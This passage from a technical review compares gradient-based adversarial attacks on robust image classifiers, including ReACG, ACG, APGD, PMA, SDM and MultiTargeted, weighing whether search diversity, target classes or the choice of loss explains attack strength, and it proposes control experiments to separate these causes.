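The gain from tuning was small. With the CW loss, the new constants changed ReACG's robust accuracy on the five models by between +0.01 and −0.16 percentage points. Another setting in the paper's table keeps the step size at 2ε for 69% of the run. With the CW loss, it did worse than the original constants on three of the five models, by 0.10 to 0.12 points, and better on the other two. With the DLR loss, it did better on four. So more time at the full step size can strengthen or weaken the attack, depending on the model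 and the loss.

### Results on 30 models

Yamamura and colleagues compared ReACG with APGD and ACG on 30 models, using 100 iterations. With the CW loss, ReACG beat APGD on 27 models, ACG on 27, and both on 25. With the DLR loss, it beat APGD on 28 and ACG on 29.

The improvements over ACG are very small. The medians below are calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | CW: models on which ReACG beat ACG | CW: median lead | DLR: models on which ReACG beat ACG | DLR: median lead |
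|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 10 | 0.075 points | 10 of 10 | 0.16 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 of 10 | 0.09 points | 9 of 10 | 0.225 points |
| ImageNet | 10 of 10 | 0.20 points | 10 of 10 | 0.24 points |

A lead of 0.20 percentage points on ImageNet is ten images out of 5,000. The leads are consistent enough that ReACG is probably a slightly stronger attack than ACG for runs of this length, but they are so small that diversity is unlikely to have a large effect.

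The 2024 paper cites the ImageNet results as support for its hypothesis, since a model with a thousand classes offers more variety. But the two CIFAR datasets make a cleaner comparison, as they did for ACG's lead over APGD. Going from ten classes to a hundred raised the median lead by only 0.015 points with CW and 0.065 with DLR.

### Which change did the work?

Yamamura and colleagues also tested ACG with each of the two changes separately, on nine of the models, three from each dataset. The table shows the average fall in robust accuracy relative to ACG, again calculated from their figures. The middle column excludes one of the nine, a CIFAR-10 model by Bai and colleagues, because its results are so different from the others.

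| Change to ACG | CW, nine models | CW, without the Bai model | DLR, nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling β | 0.03 points | 0.04 points | 0.10 points |
| Later checkpoints | 0.02 points | 0.06 points | 0.09 points |
| Both (ReACG) | 0.04 points | 0.08 points | 0.23 points |

Later checkpoints helped about as much as rescaling did, improving the attack on seven of the nine models with either loss. They are a more useful test of the causal claim than rescaling because they give the attack more time to take long steps without changing the formula for the direction. However, they also leave less time for refining, so the result measures the net effect of more exploring and less refining.

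On output diversity, ReACG stayed with a single CW target class on fewer images than ACG did, and its maximum number of classes visited on any one image was higher. Both halves of the hypothesis thus have some support, but from different attacks. The published plots of movement compare ACG with the version that only rescales β, while the class counts compare ACG with the full ReACG. The extra classes could come entirely from the later checkpoints, not from the longer moves that rescaling produced. Counting classes for each version separately would settle this without a new attack.

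Even then, a higher count wouldn't show that the extra classes led to successes, because ACG often switches class and then returns to the one it started with. To test for that link, one would take the images where ReACG succeeded and ACG failed, and check whether ReACG succeeded with a class that ACG never approached.

### Where the stronger diversifier loses

ReACG's wider search does not always give it an advantage over ACG in longer runs. On the CIFAR models, ReACG reduced robust accuracy more than ACG did in runs of 50 to about 200 iterations, but ACG was ahead at 400 and 1,000 iterations. On ImageNet, ReACG stayed ahead at every length. ReACG also kept its lead when both attacks used several restarts.

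The reversal suggests that part of ReACG's advantage is speed. If large values of β make ACG waste iterations, limiting them helps most when there are few iterations. But speed alone would make the two curves meet rather than cross, so ReACG must also have some disadvantage in long runs.

Rescaling may remove rare jumps that eventually reach a distant adversarial example. This can happen at the second iteration, because ACG's first direction is the starting gradient *g*<sup>(0)</sup>. With the 2022 sign, the rescaled coefficient is then always 1/‖*g*<sup>(0)</sup>‖, which is positive, so when ReACG rescales at that iteration, it turns a possible backward jump into ordinary momentum. Alternatively, the new checkpoints may keep the step size at its full value for too much of a long run (430 of 1,000 iterations instead of 220). Running the two partial versions for 1,000 iterations would help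 distinguish these explanations.

Bai and colleagues' models, which each combine two networks, are a clearer problem for the claim. The table gives robust accuracy with the CW loss, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Model by Bai and colleagues | APGD | ACG | ReACG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.42% | 69.78% | 70.10% |
| CIFAR-100, higher ordinary accuracy | 40.70% | 41.64% | 41.60% |
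| CIFAR-100, lower ordinary accuracy | 37.47% | 37.66% | 37.48% |

On the CIFAR-10 model, the attack became weaker with each move towards a wider search. Later checkpoints alone weakened ACG by 0.26 points, while rescaling alone weakened it by only 0.05. This is the best evidence that too much time at the full step size can weaken an attack. The pattern didn't hold on the CIFAR-100 models, where ReACG did slightly better than ACG on both and came within one image of APGD on the second.

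ReACG still broke some images in this group that APGD missed, and Yamamura and colleagues conclude that running both attacks would work well. That is reasonable, but ReACG's wider search also missed images that APGD's narrower search found, and on at least the first two models it missed more images than it added.

The same group soon made a more moderate claim. In *Appropriate Balance of Diversification and Intensification Improves Performance and Efficiency*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) link success to a balance of the two rather than to diversity alone. The Bai results and the crossing curves fit this claim better than the original one. But it is hard to test unless researchers specify the right balance for a given model in advance, since any failure could otherwise be explained as too much or too little diversity.

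### Direction, distance and diversity change together

Nearly all these experiments share a confound. While the step size is 2ε, the signs of the search direction determine which corners the attack visits, and the corners determine both how far it moves and its DI. Changing DI during this phase therefore means sending the attack to different points, which may be better or worse for reasons unrelated to their spread.

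Switching the update rule, removing negative β and rescaling β all change the direction, which also changes the distance. Only the later checkpoints keep the same direction formula, but they change the step lengths and the time for refinement.

Something other than diversity could explain the gains. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) describes an attack that alternates between the real limits and wider ones, so the search can temporarily leave the feasible region. Its final examples obey the real limits, and it achieved higher success rates than AutoAttack on 105 robust models. The paper attributes this to promising regions the search finds outside the limits. ACG never leaves the feasible region, but its long moves may help for a related reason, because they can take it away from a corner where projection cancels every step. Escaping once might be enough to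 make the attack succeed, in which case any further diversity would be a by-product.

The target classes support the same conclusion. In nearly all the images that only ACG attacked successfully, its final target class differed from APGD's. An attack could succeed on those images without a high DI by switching once to the right target class. Variety of target classes is therefore a more plausible cause of ACG's lead than spread in the input space, though neither has been tested separately.

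### An experiment that would separate them

A useful control would be an attack that moves as far as ACG but ignores β. At every iteration with a step size of 2ε, the experimenter counts how many of each image's pixel values ACG moves from one limit to the other. The control attack starts with the gradient's signs and reverses randomly chosen ones until the same number of pixel values move from one limit to the other. Its moves are as long as ACG's, except for small differences at very dark and very bright pixels. Both attacks then continue with the same gradient steps and step-size schedule.

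The control could match ACG's moves and still spread less, because it might keep returning to the same area. The experimenter would therefore have to adjust which pixel values the control reverses until its DI also matches ACG's. If the control then succeeded on as many images as ACG, the spread would be enough to explain ACG's lead. If it did no better than APGD, the lead would depend on where conjugate-gradient search goes, regardless of how widely it ranges.

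The black-box experiment by Yuan and colleagues comes closer to isolating diversity than any of the ACG experiments, because its uniform and varied sets of directions were the same size and came from the same kind of source image. But sets that happen to be more varied may also differ in other ways.

A second test would isolate the choice of class. Take the images that ACG breaks and APGD misses, about 68 per CIFAR-10 model on average, and run APGD on them again with a loss aimed at the class that ACG reached:

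$$L(x) = z_t(x) - z_c(x)$$

Here *t* is ACG's final class and *c* is the correct one. If APGD now succeeds on most of these images, ACG's advantage lay in finding which wrong class to target, and gradient steps were good enough to reach it. If APGD still fails, conjugate-gradient search also helps reach a given class. This test needs a control too, because any second run of APGD may succeed on a few more images. The control could be a run aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class.

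Choosing different starting points can vary the outputs without changing the update rule. Tashiro and colleagues choose starting points that push the model's scores in random directions, and both APGD and ACG could start from such points. If ACG's lead over APGD comes from output diversity, that lead should shrink when APGD gets this diversity from its starting points.

All three tests should include ordinary models as well as the outlier. The typical lead is 45 images in 10,000, so total success rates could easily hide a difference. The comparison should therefore count the images that one attack breaks and the other misses. It should also include the Bai models, where an explanation based on diversity has to predict that the wider search will lose.

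## Can restarts, target classes or different losses give the same diversity?

Besides changing the update rule, an attacker can vary an attack by starting from other points, targeting other wrong classes or maximising a different loss. All of these attacks compute gradients, and one gradient takes about the same time in each, so a fair comparison gives every method the same total number of gradient steps.

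### Random restarts

Restarts add little to APGD. On five of the models that Yamamura and colleagues attacked in 2022, going from one run to five raised APGD's success rate by 0.08 to 0.94 percentage points and ACG's by 0.27 to 2.37 points (based on the success rates in an earlier table). ACG gained more than APGD on all five models.

Restarts therefore seem to work better combined with the conjugate-gradient direction than as a substitute for it. The update rules suggest a reason, though nobody seems to have tested it. On a nearly linear model, a first step of 2ε takes most random starts to the same corner. ACG's second direction can still differ between those starts, because a small difference in how the gradient changed can flip many signs. Random starts that lead APGD along the same path may therefore lead ACG along different ones.

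With a fixed budget, each restart also shortens the runs. The supplement to *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* splits 100 iterations of its PMA attack into one, two or five runs on six models. Splitting weakened the attack. Compared with one run of 100, robust accuracy was 0.01 to 0.08 points higher with two runs of 50 and 0.23 to 0.46 points higher with five runs of 20. With longer runs, restarting hardly matters. For ACG, a single run of 500 iterations did almost as well as five runs of 100.

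### Starting points that vary the class scores

Random starts fail for a reason that pictures with one or two pixel values hide. Take the earlier example of a decoy class, but let *ū* be the average change of all 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR image, in units of ε. The score differences from the correct class are

$$\text{dog: } 0.5\bar u - 0.7, \qquad \text{frog: } -1.5\bar u - 1$$

The dog class is the decoy, and PGD finds the frog class only if it starts where *ū* is below −0.15. With a single pixel value, 42.5% of random starts are below this threshold. With 3,072 independent values, the random changes nearly cancel out, and *ū* has a standard deviation of 1/√(3 × 3,072), or 1/96. The threshold is 14 standard deviations below the mean, so practically no random start reaches it.

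Tashiro and colleagues avoid this by randomising the outputs. Their method, Output Diversified Sampling, draws a weight between −1 and 1 for every class and follows the gradient of the weighted sum of class scores. If *z*(*x*) is the list of scores and *w* the list of weights, the direction and the update are

$$v(x) = \frac{\nabla_x (w^{\top} z(x))}{\lVert \nabla_x (w^{\top} z(x)) \rVert_2}, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \text{sign}(v(x^{(k)}))\right)$$

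After two such steps the ordinary attack takes over from the point reached. Each restart draws new weights.

Suppose the correct class's score stays constant in the example. The weighted sum then has slope 0.5*w*<sub>dog</sub> − 1.5*w*<sub>frog</sub> along *ū*, which is as likely to be negative as positive. If it is negative and the two steps carry the image past −0.15, PGD reaches frog. Each restart therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of five restarts succeeds 97% of the time. ACG's update rule wouldn't help here, because the scores are linear and dog still leads at the first corner, so ACG stops where PGD stops.

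The table gives results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Tashiro and colleagues took the two figures for 180,000 gradient steps from earlier work, and their own step counts include the two sampling steps in each run.

| Attack | Steps × runs | Gradient steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, random starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 46.06% |
| PGD, output-diversified starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 44.45% |
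| PGD, random starts, tuned | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.03% |
| PGD, output-diversified starts, tuned | 150 × 20 | 3,000 | 44.00% |

With the same amount of computation, the new starting points lowered robust accuracy by 1.61 points. With random starts, PGD needed 450 times as many gradient steps to lower it about as much. The gain was 1.2 points on an ImageNet model and 0.1 on an MNIST model. All three gains are over plain PGD, which is weaker than APGD, so they aren't directly comparable with ACG's typical lead of half a point over APGD.

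The sampling direction adds diversity beyond what two extra gradient steps would give. When Tashiro and colleagues replaced the sampling steps with ordinary PGD steps, the average distance between score lists was 0.43, compared with 6.41 for output-diversified starts. They suggest that the method helps most on strongly nonlinear models, and that this explains its small gain on MNIST. But the method can also help without nonlinearity, as in the example above, where the scores are exactly linear.

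Random weights still waste runs, because half of them push the wrong way in the example and a much larger share may do so on a real model. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) criticises random sampling for ignoring the model under attack. Its attack, A³, records which output directions worked in the first restart and uses them to choose later starting points. It also stops attacking images that look hard to break and uses the saved iterations on the others.

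The step budget could explain why A³ ranks above ACG in *SoK* but mostly below it in the supplement about PMA. The ACG figures in *SoK* come from five runs of 100 steps, whereas each attack in the supplement had only 100 steps in total. A³ has to use some of its steps to identify which directions work, and a total of 100 leaves few steps for using that information.

### Aiming at each wrong class

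A more direct way to deal with decoys is to try the wrong classes one at a time. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), the source of the decoy example, proposed this method and called it MultiTargeted. For each wrong class *t*, the attack maximises *z*<sub>t</sub> − *z*<sub>c</sub>, the difference between that class's score and the correct class's score. In the example, it fails on dog and then succeeds on frog, without relying on luck.

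The number of runs grows with the number of classes, from nine for a CIFAR-10 model to 999 for an ImageNet model, unless the attack tries only the leading candidates. With 180,000 gradient steps each, MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model in the table by 0.48 points more than tuned PGD did. On the MNIST model, again with equal compute, MultiTargeted was slightly weaker, leaving robust accuracy at 88.36% compared with 88.21% for tuned PGD.

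*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) compares attacks that all use APGD, on nine models under the ℓ∞ distance. Targeting several classes in turn left robust accuracy 0.59 to 2.19 points lower than ordinary APGD with the DLR loss. On six of the models, the ordinary attack had a single run of 100 steps, and the targeted attack took five to seven times as long.

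On the other three models, the ordinary attack had five restarts. The targeted version still reduced robust accuracy by 0.59 to 1.33 points more, and took only 1.7 to 1.8 times as long. On these models, using gradient steps to try new target classes was evidently more effective than using them on new random starts. This fits the 2022 finding that ACG and APGD nearly always ended with different target classes on images that only ACG broke.

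### AutoAttack and other combinations

AutoAttack combines different losses, target classes and attack algorithms. It runs APGD with cross-entropy, targeted APGD with the DLR loss, FAB, and Square Attack, which is a random search that doesn't use gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity's results show that an extra attack may add little to one that already tries several target classes. They combined targeted APGD with various untargeted versions on twelve models, including three under the ℓ2 distance. On eleven models, robust accuracy under the combined attacks was within 0.08 points of that under targeted APGD alone. On the twelfth, the best combination lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.20 points.

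Some of the combinations scored slightly worse than the targeted attack alone. That would be impossible if both scores used the same targeted run, so the differences must include some variation between runs. Yamamura and colleagues found similarly small differences when they put ACG into AutoAttack. In such an ensemble, targeted APGD has probably already found most of the classes that ACG would have found by jumping.

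The drawback of an ensemble is its running time. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, whose attack temporarily lets the search leave the feasible region, gives times of about 115 and 177 hours for evaluating two recent robust models with an ensemble on one graphics processor. An attack that finds most of the same adversarial examples in one short run is useful even if it finds no others.

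Yamamura and some of the same colleagues took a different approach in *Appropriate Balance of Diversification and Intensification Improves Performance and Efficiency* (2024), varying both the search direction and the objective function. They argue that most gradient attacks rely on restarts to find different local maxima, but restarts provided only limited diversification in their experiments. They combine their multi-directions/objectives strategy with one that tries several target classes to form the Efficient Diversified Attack.

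This attack beat recently proposed attacks on about 36 of 41 robust convolutional networks (around 88%) and on all ten more advanced models, which included transformers. These results show that mixing search directions, objectives and targets works on many architectures. They can't be attributed to the search directions alone, because the attack varies all three. The 88% figure also doesn't measure how large the leads were.

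MOS-Attack, by Guo and colleagues, searches for a small set of altered images together, so that different images can do well on different losses. It then analyses which losses worked well in combination, so later attacks can use fewer of them. Combining losses sequentially is simpler, because the attack works on a single image and changes its loss during the run.

### Changing the loss during a run

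Of these changes, the one that takes the least compute affects only the first gradient. In Variant A, Al-Najjar and Jelasity compute that gradient from cross-entropy, then run APGD with DLR as usual. Variant B swaps the two losses. Variant A+ adds a few steps between the two phases to push the image away from the tenth-ranked class. The table gives robust accuracy after one run of 100 steps, except for the targeted attack, which runs once for each class it tries.

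| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 70.28% | 44.06% | 37.43% |
| DLR throughout | 68.23% | 39.59% | 32.52% |
| Variant A: cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 39.00% | 31.44% |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 38.94% | 31.40% |
| Variant B: DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 43.01% | 36.45% |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 38.81% | 31.28% |

On all nine ℓ∞ models, Variant A lowered robust accuracy by 0.21 to 1.10 points more than DLR did, and Variant A+ by 0.43 to 1.49 points more. Neither took noticeably longer. In 2022, replacing APGD with ACG improved the attack by a median of 0.93 points with the DLR loss, though on other models and with five restarts. Changing the first gradient can therefore help about as much as changing the update rule.

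The reason one gradient matters so much isn't obvious. APGD's first step takes it to a corner of the box, so a different first gradient can put it on quite a different path. Cross-entropy pushes towards all the wrong classes, so the first corner may also depend less on a decoy.

There may also be an accidental cause. APGD stores the highest loss so far, and in Variant A the first stored value comes from cross-entropy, which is always positive. DLR is negative until the attack succeeds. Unless the code resets the stored value, no unsuccessful point can exceed it, so APGD returns to the starting point every time it halves its step size. The attack would then be a series of shorter searches from the same point, each with smaller steps. Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't mention a reset, but checking their code would show whether there is one.

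As printed, the objective for the extra steps in Variant A+ raises the correct class's score relative to that of the tenth-ranked class, so these steps don't directly attack the prediction. Their benefit resembles that of output-diversified starts, where a random push can also raise the correct class's score before the main attack begins.

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss more often. The method is motivated by a weakness of cross-entropy, which depends only on the correct class's probability. In one example, the model gives the correct class 30.25% and its strongest rival 20.24% on an altered image, so the attack fails despite a loss of 1.196. On another image, the model gives the correct class 34.74% and a rival 57.45%, so the attack succeeds with a lower loss of 1.057.

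With ten classes, the gap can be much wider. An attack can succeed once the probability of the correct class falls below 50%, where the cross-entropy is 0.69. But the correct class can still have the highest probability at barely more than 10%, if the other nine share the rest equally, and the loss is then almost 2.30. An optimiser that maximises cross-entropy perfectly may therefore pass over an adversarial example and end at a point with higher loss that the model still classifies correctly.

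SDM, short for Sequential Difference Maximization, divides its steps into stages and repeats the whole sequence in cycles. A run of 100 steps has two cycles of five stages, each with ten steps. The first stage lowers the correct class's probability *P*<sub>c</sub>. While the attack is still failing, stage *n* maximises, apart from a tiny constant,

$$L_n = \frac{P_\tau - P_c}{P_\tau - P_{(n)}}, \qquad n \ge 3$$

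where *P*<sub>τ</sub> is the highest wrong-class probability and *P*<sub>(n)</sub> is the *n*th highest of all. Suppose the model gives cat, the correct class, 40%, and dog, frog and deer 30%, 20% and 10%. In stage three the loss is −0.1/0.1 = −1. If 5% moves from frog to deer, the loss rises to −0.1/0.15, or −0.67, although dog is no closer to overtaking cat. The loss thus rewards the attack for suppressing dog's rivals as well as for closing the gap.

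In stage two, *P*<sub>(2)</sub> equals *P*<sub>τ</sub>, so only the tiny constant remains in the denominator. The scale of a loss doesn't affect sign steps, so this stage maximises the probability margin *P*<sub>τ</sub> − *P*<sub>c</sub>. PMA is based on the same margin.

Liu and colleagues compared SDM with other attacks on adversarially trained models, allowing each attack 500 steps. On a ResNet-34 network for CIFAR-10, averaged over four versions of adversarial training, SDM's success rate was 4.23 points higher than APGD's. The Carlini–Wagner attack, limited to the same box, also beat APGD, and SDM beat it by only 1.8 points. Much of SDM's advantage over APGD therefore probably comes from APGD's loss, which seems to have been cross-entropy.

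The settings may have weakened APGD too. It had ten runs of 50 steps instead of one run of 500, and Liu and colleagues list its step size as 2/255, though APGD normally starts at 16/255. In their comparison of smaller budgets, APGD's ten steps were split into five runs of two steps each, so its poor results with small budgets are weak evidence of how it would perform in a single run.

Liu and colleagues also recorded which images each attack caused one of these models to misclassify. The table shows their figures alongside the 2022 average for ACG and APGD on 42 CIFAR-10 models.

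| First attack | Second attack | Only the first succeeds | Only the second succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACG | APGD | 0.68% | 0.06% |
| APGD | PGD | 0.73% | under 0.03% |
| Carlini–Wagner | PGD | 1.57% | 1.84% |
| SDM | APGD | 1.51% | about 0% |

In the first two rows, where the update rule differs, the stronger attack breaks nearly everything that the weaker one breaks. The Carlini–Wagner attack and PGD have similar success rates but fail on different images, and running both breaks 58.12% of the images, against 56.55% for PGD alone. A change of objective can thus make two attacks complement each other, as a change of optimiser hardly did here. (The Carlini–Wagner attack may differ from PGD in more than its loss, so the comparison isn't clean.)

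### Does the loss now matter more than the update rule?

The closest thing to a direct answer is in the PMA supplement. One comparison uses sign steps with different losses, and another includes ACG. Two CIFAR-10 models appear in both comparisons, and each has the same PMA result in both, so the figures can be compared. All the attacks used 100 steps.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, first model | Robust accuracy, second model |
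|---|---|---|
| Sign steps, cross-entropy | 70.65% | 70.31% |
| Sign steps, DLR | 68.65% | 68.31% |
| ACG | 68.63% | 68.26% |
| Sign steps, probability margin | 68.47% | 68.10% |
| PMA | 67.72% | 67.33% |

Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered robust accuracy by exactly 2 points on both models. ACG did no better than sign steps with DLR, and their results differed by at most two images in 10,000 on the first model and five on the second. The supplement doesn't specify ACG's loss or how the sign-step attacks set their step sizes, so this isn't a controlled test of conjugate gradients. Still, this result from outside Yamamura's group suggests that a well-chosen loss can make plain sign steps as strong as ACG.

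The choice among the better losses matters much less. The probability margin improved on DLR by about 0.2 points, while the complete PMA attack improved on the plain probability margin by about 0.75. Most of PMA's lead over ACG therefore comes from something other than the margin formula.

PMA's lead over ACG is also smaller than it appears across all seven models. Two of the models share the same ACG and A³ figures, and on the other five the lead is between 0.91 and 0.98 points. The lead is 0.96 points on one of the two and 3.44 on the other. The 0.96 fits the range of the other five, so the 3.44 probably comes from the row with the copying error.

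PMA is also nearly as strong as AutoAttack and takes far less time. On five ImageNet models and images from CC1M, a collection of about a million captioned pictures, robust accuracy was 0.10 to 0.76 points higher under PMA than under AutoAttack. With sign steps and cross-entropy, it was 3.48 to 12.82 points higher than under AutoAttack. On the one model with published running times, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328.

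For attacks of about 100 steps on robust image classifiers, moving away from cross-entropy therefore matters more than switching from APGD to ACG. The 2022 results showed that the update rule still makes a difference when the loss is the same, but the difference is smaller, at least for attacks that don't already use a good loss.

None of the experiments with PMA, SDM or Variant A measured the spread of search points or counted target classes, so these newer results don't show that a better loss works by making the search more diverse. SDM's later stages may reduce output diversity, since they move probability away from the classes competing with the leading wrong class. Those stages could strengthen an attack by focusing it on one class, whereas MultiTargeted strengthens it by trying many.

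The next test is to run ACG's update rule with these losses, but a loss that changes partway through would cause problems. If the loss changes between two search points, the difference between their gradients also includes the change of loss, which may make β large or negative. An implementation should set β to zero at each switch, then let the conjugate-gradient direction build up again. For SDM with 100 steps, β would be reset every ten steps, which may leave the conjugate-gradient rule little time to make a difference.
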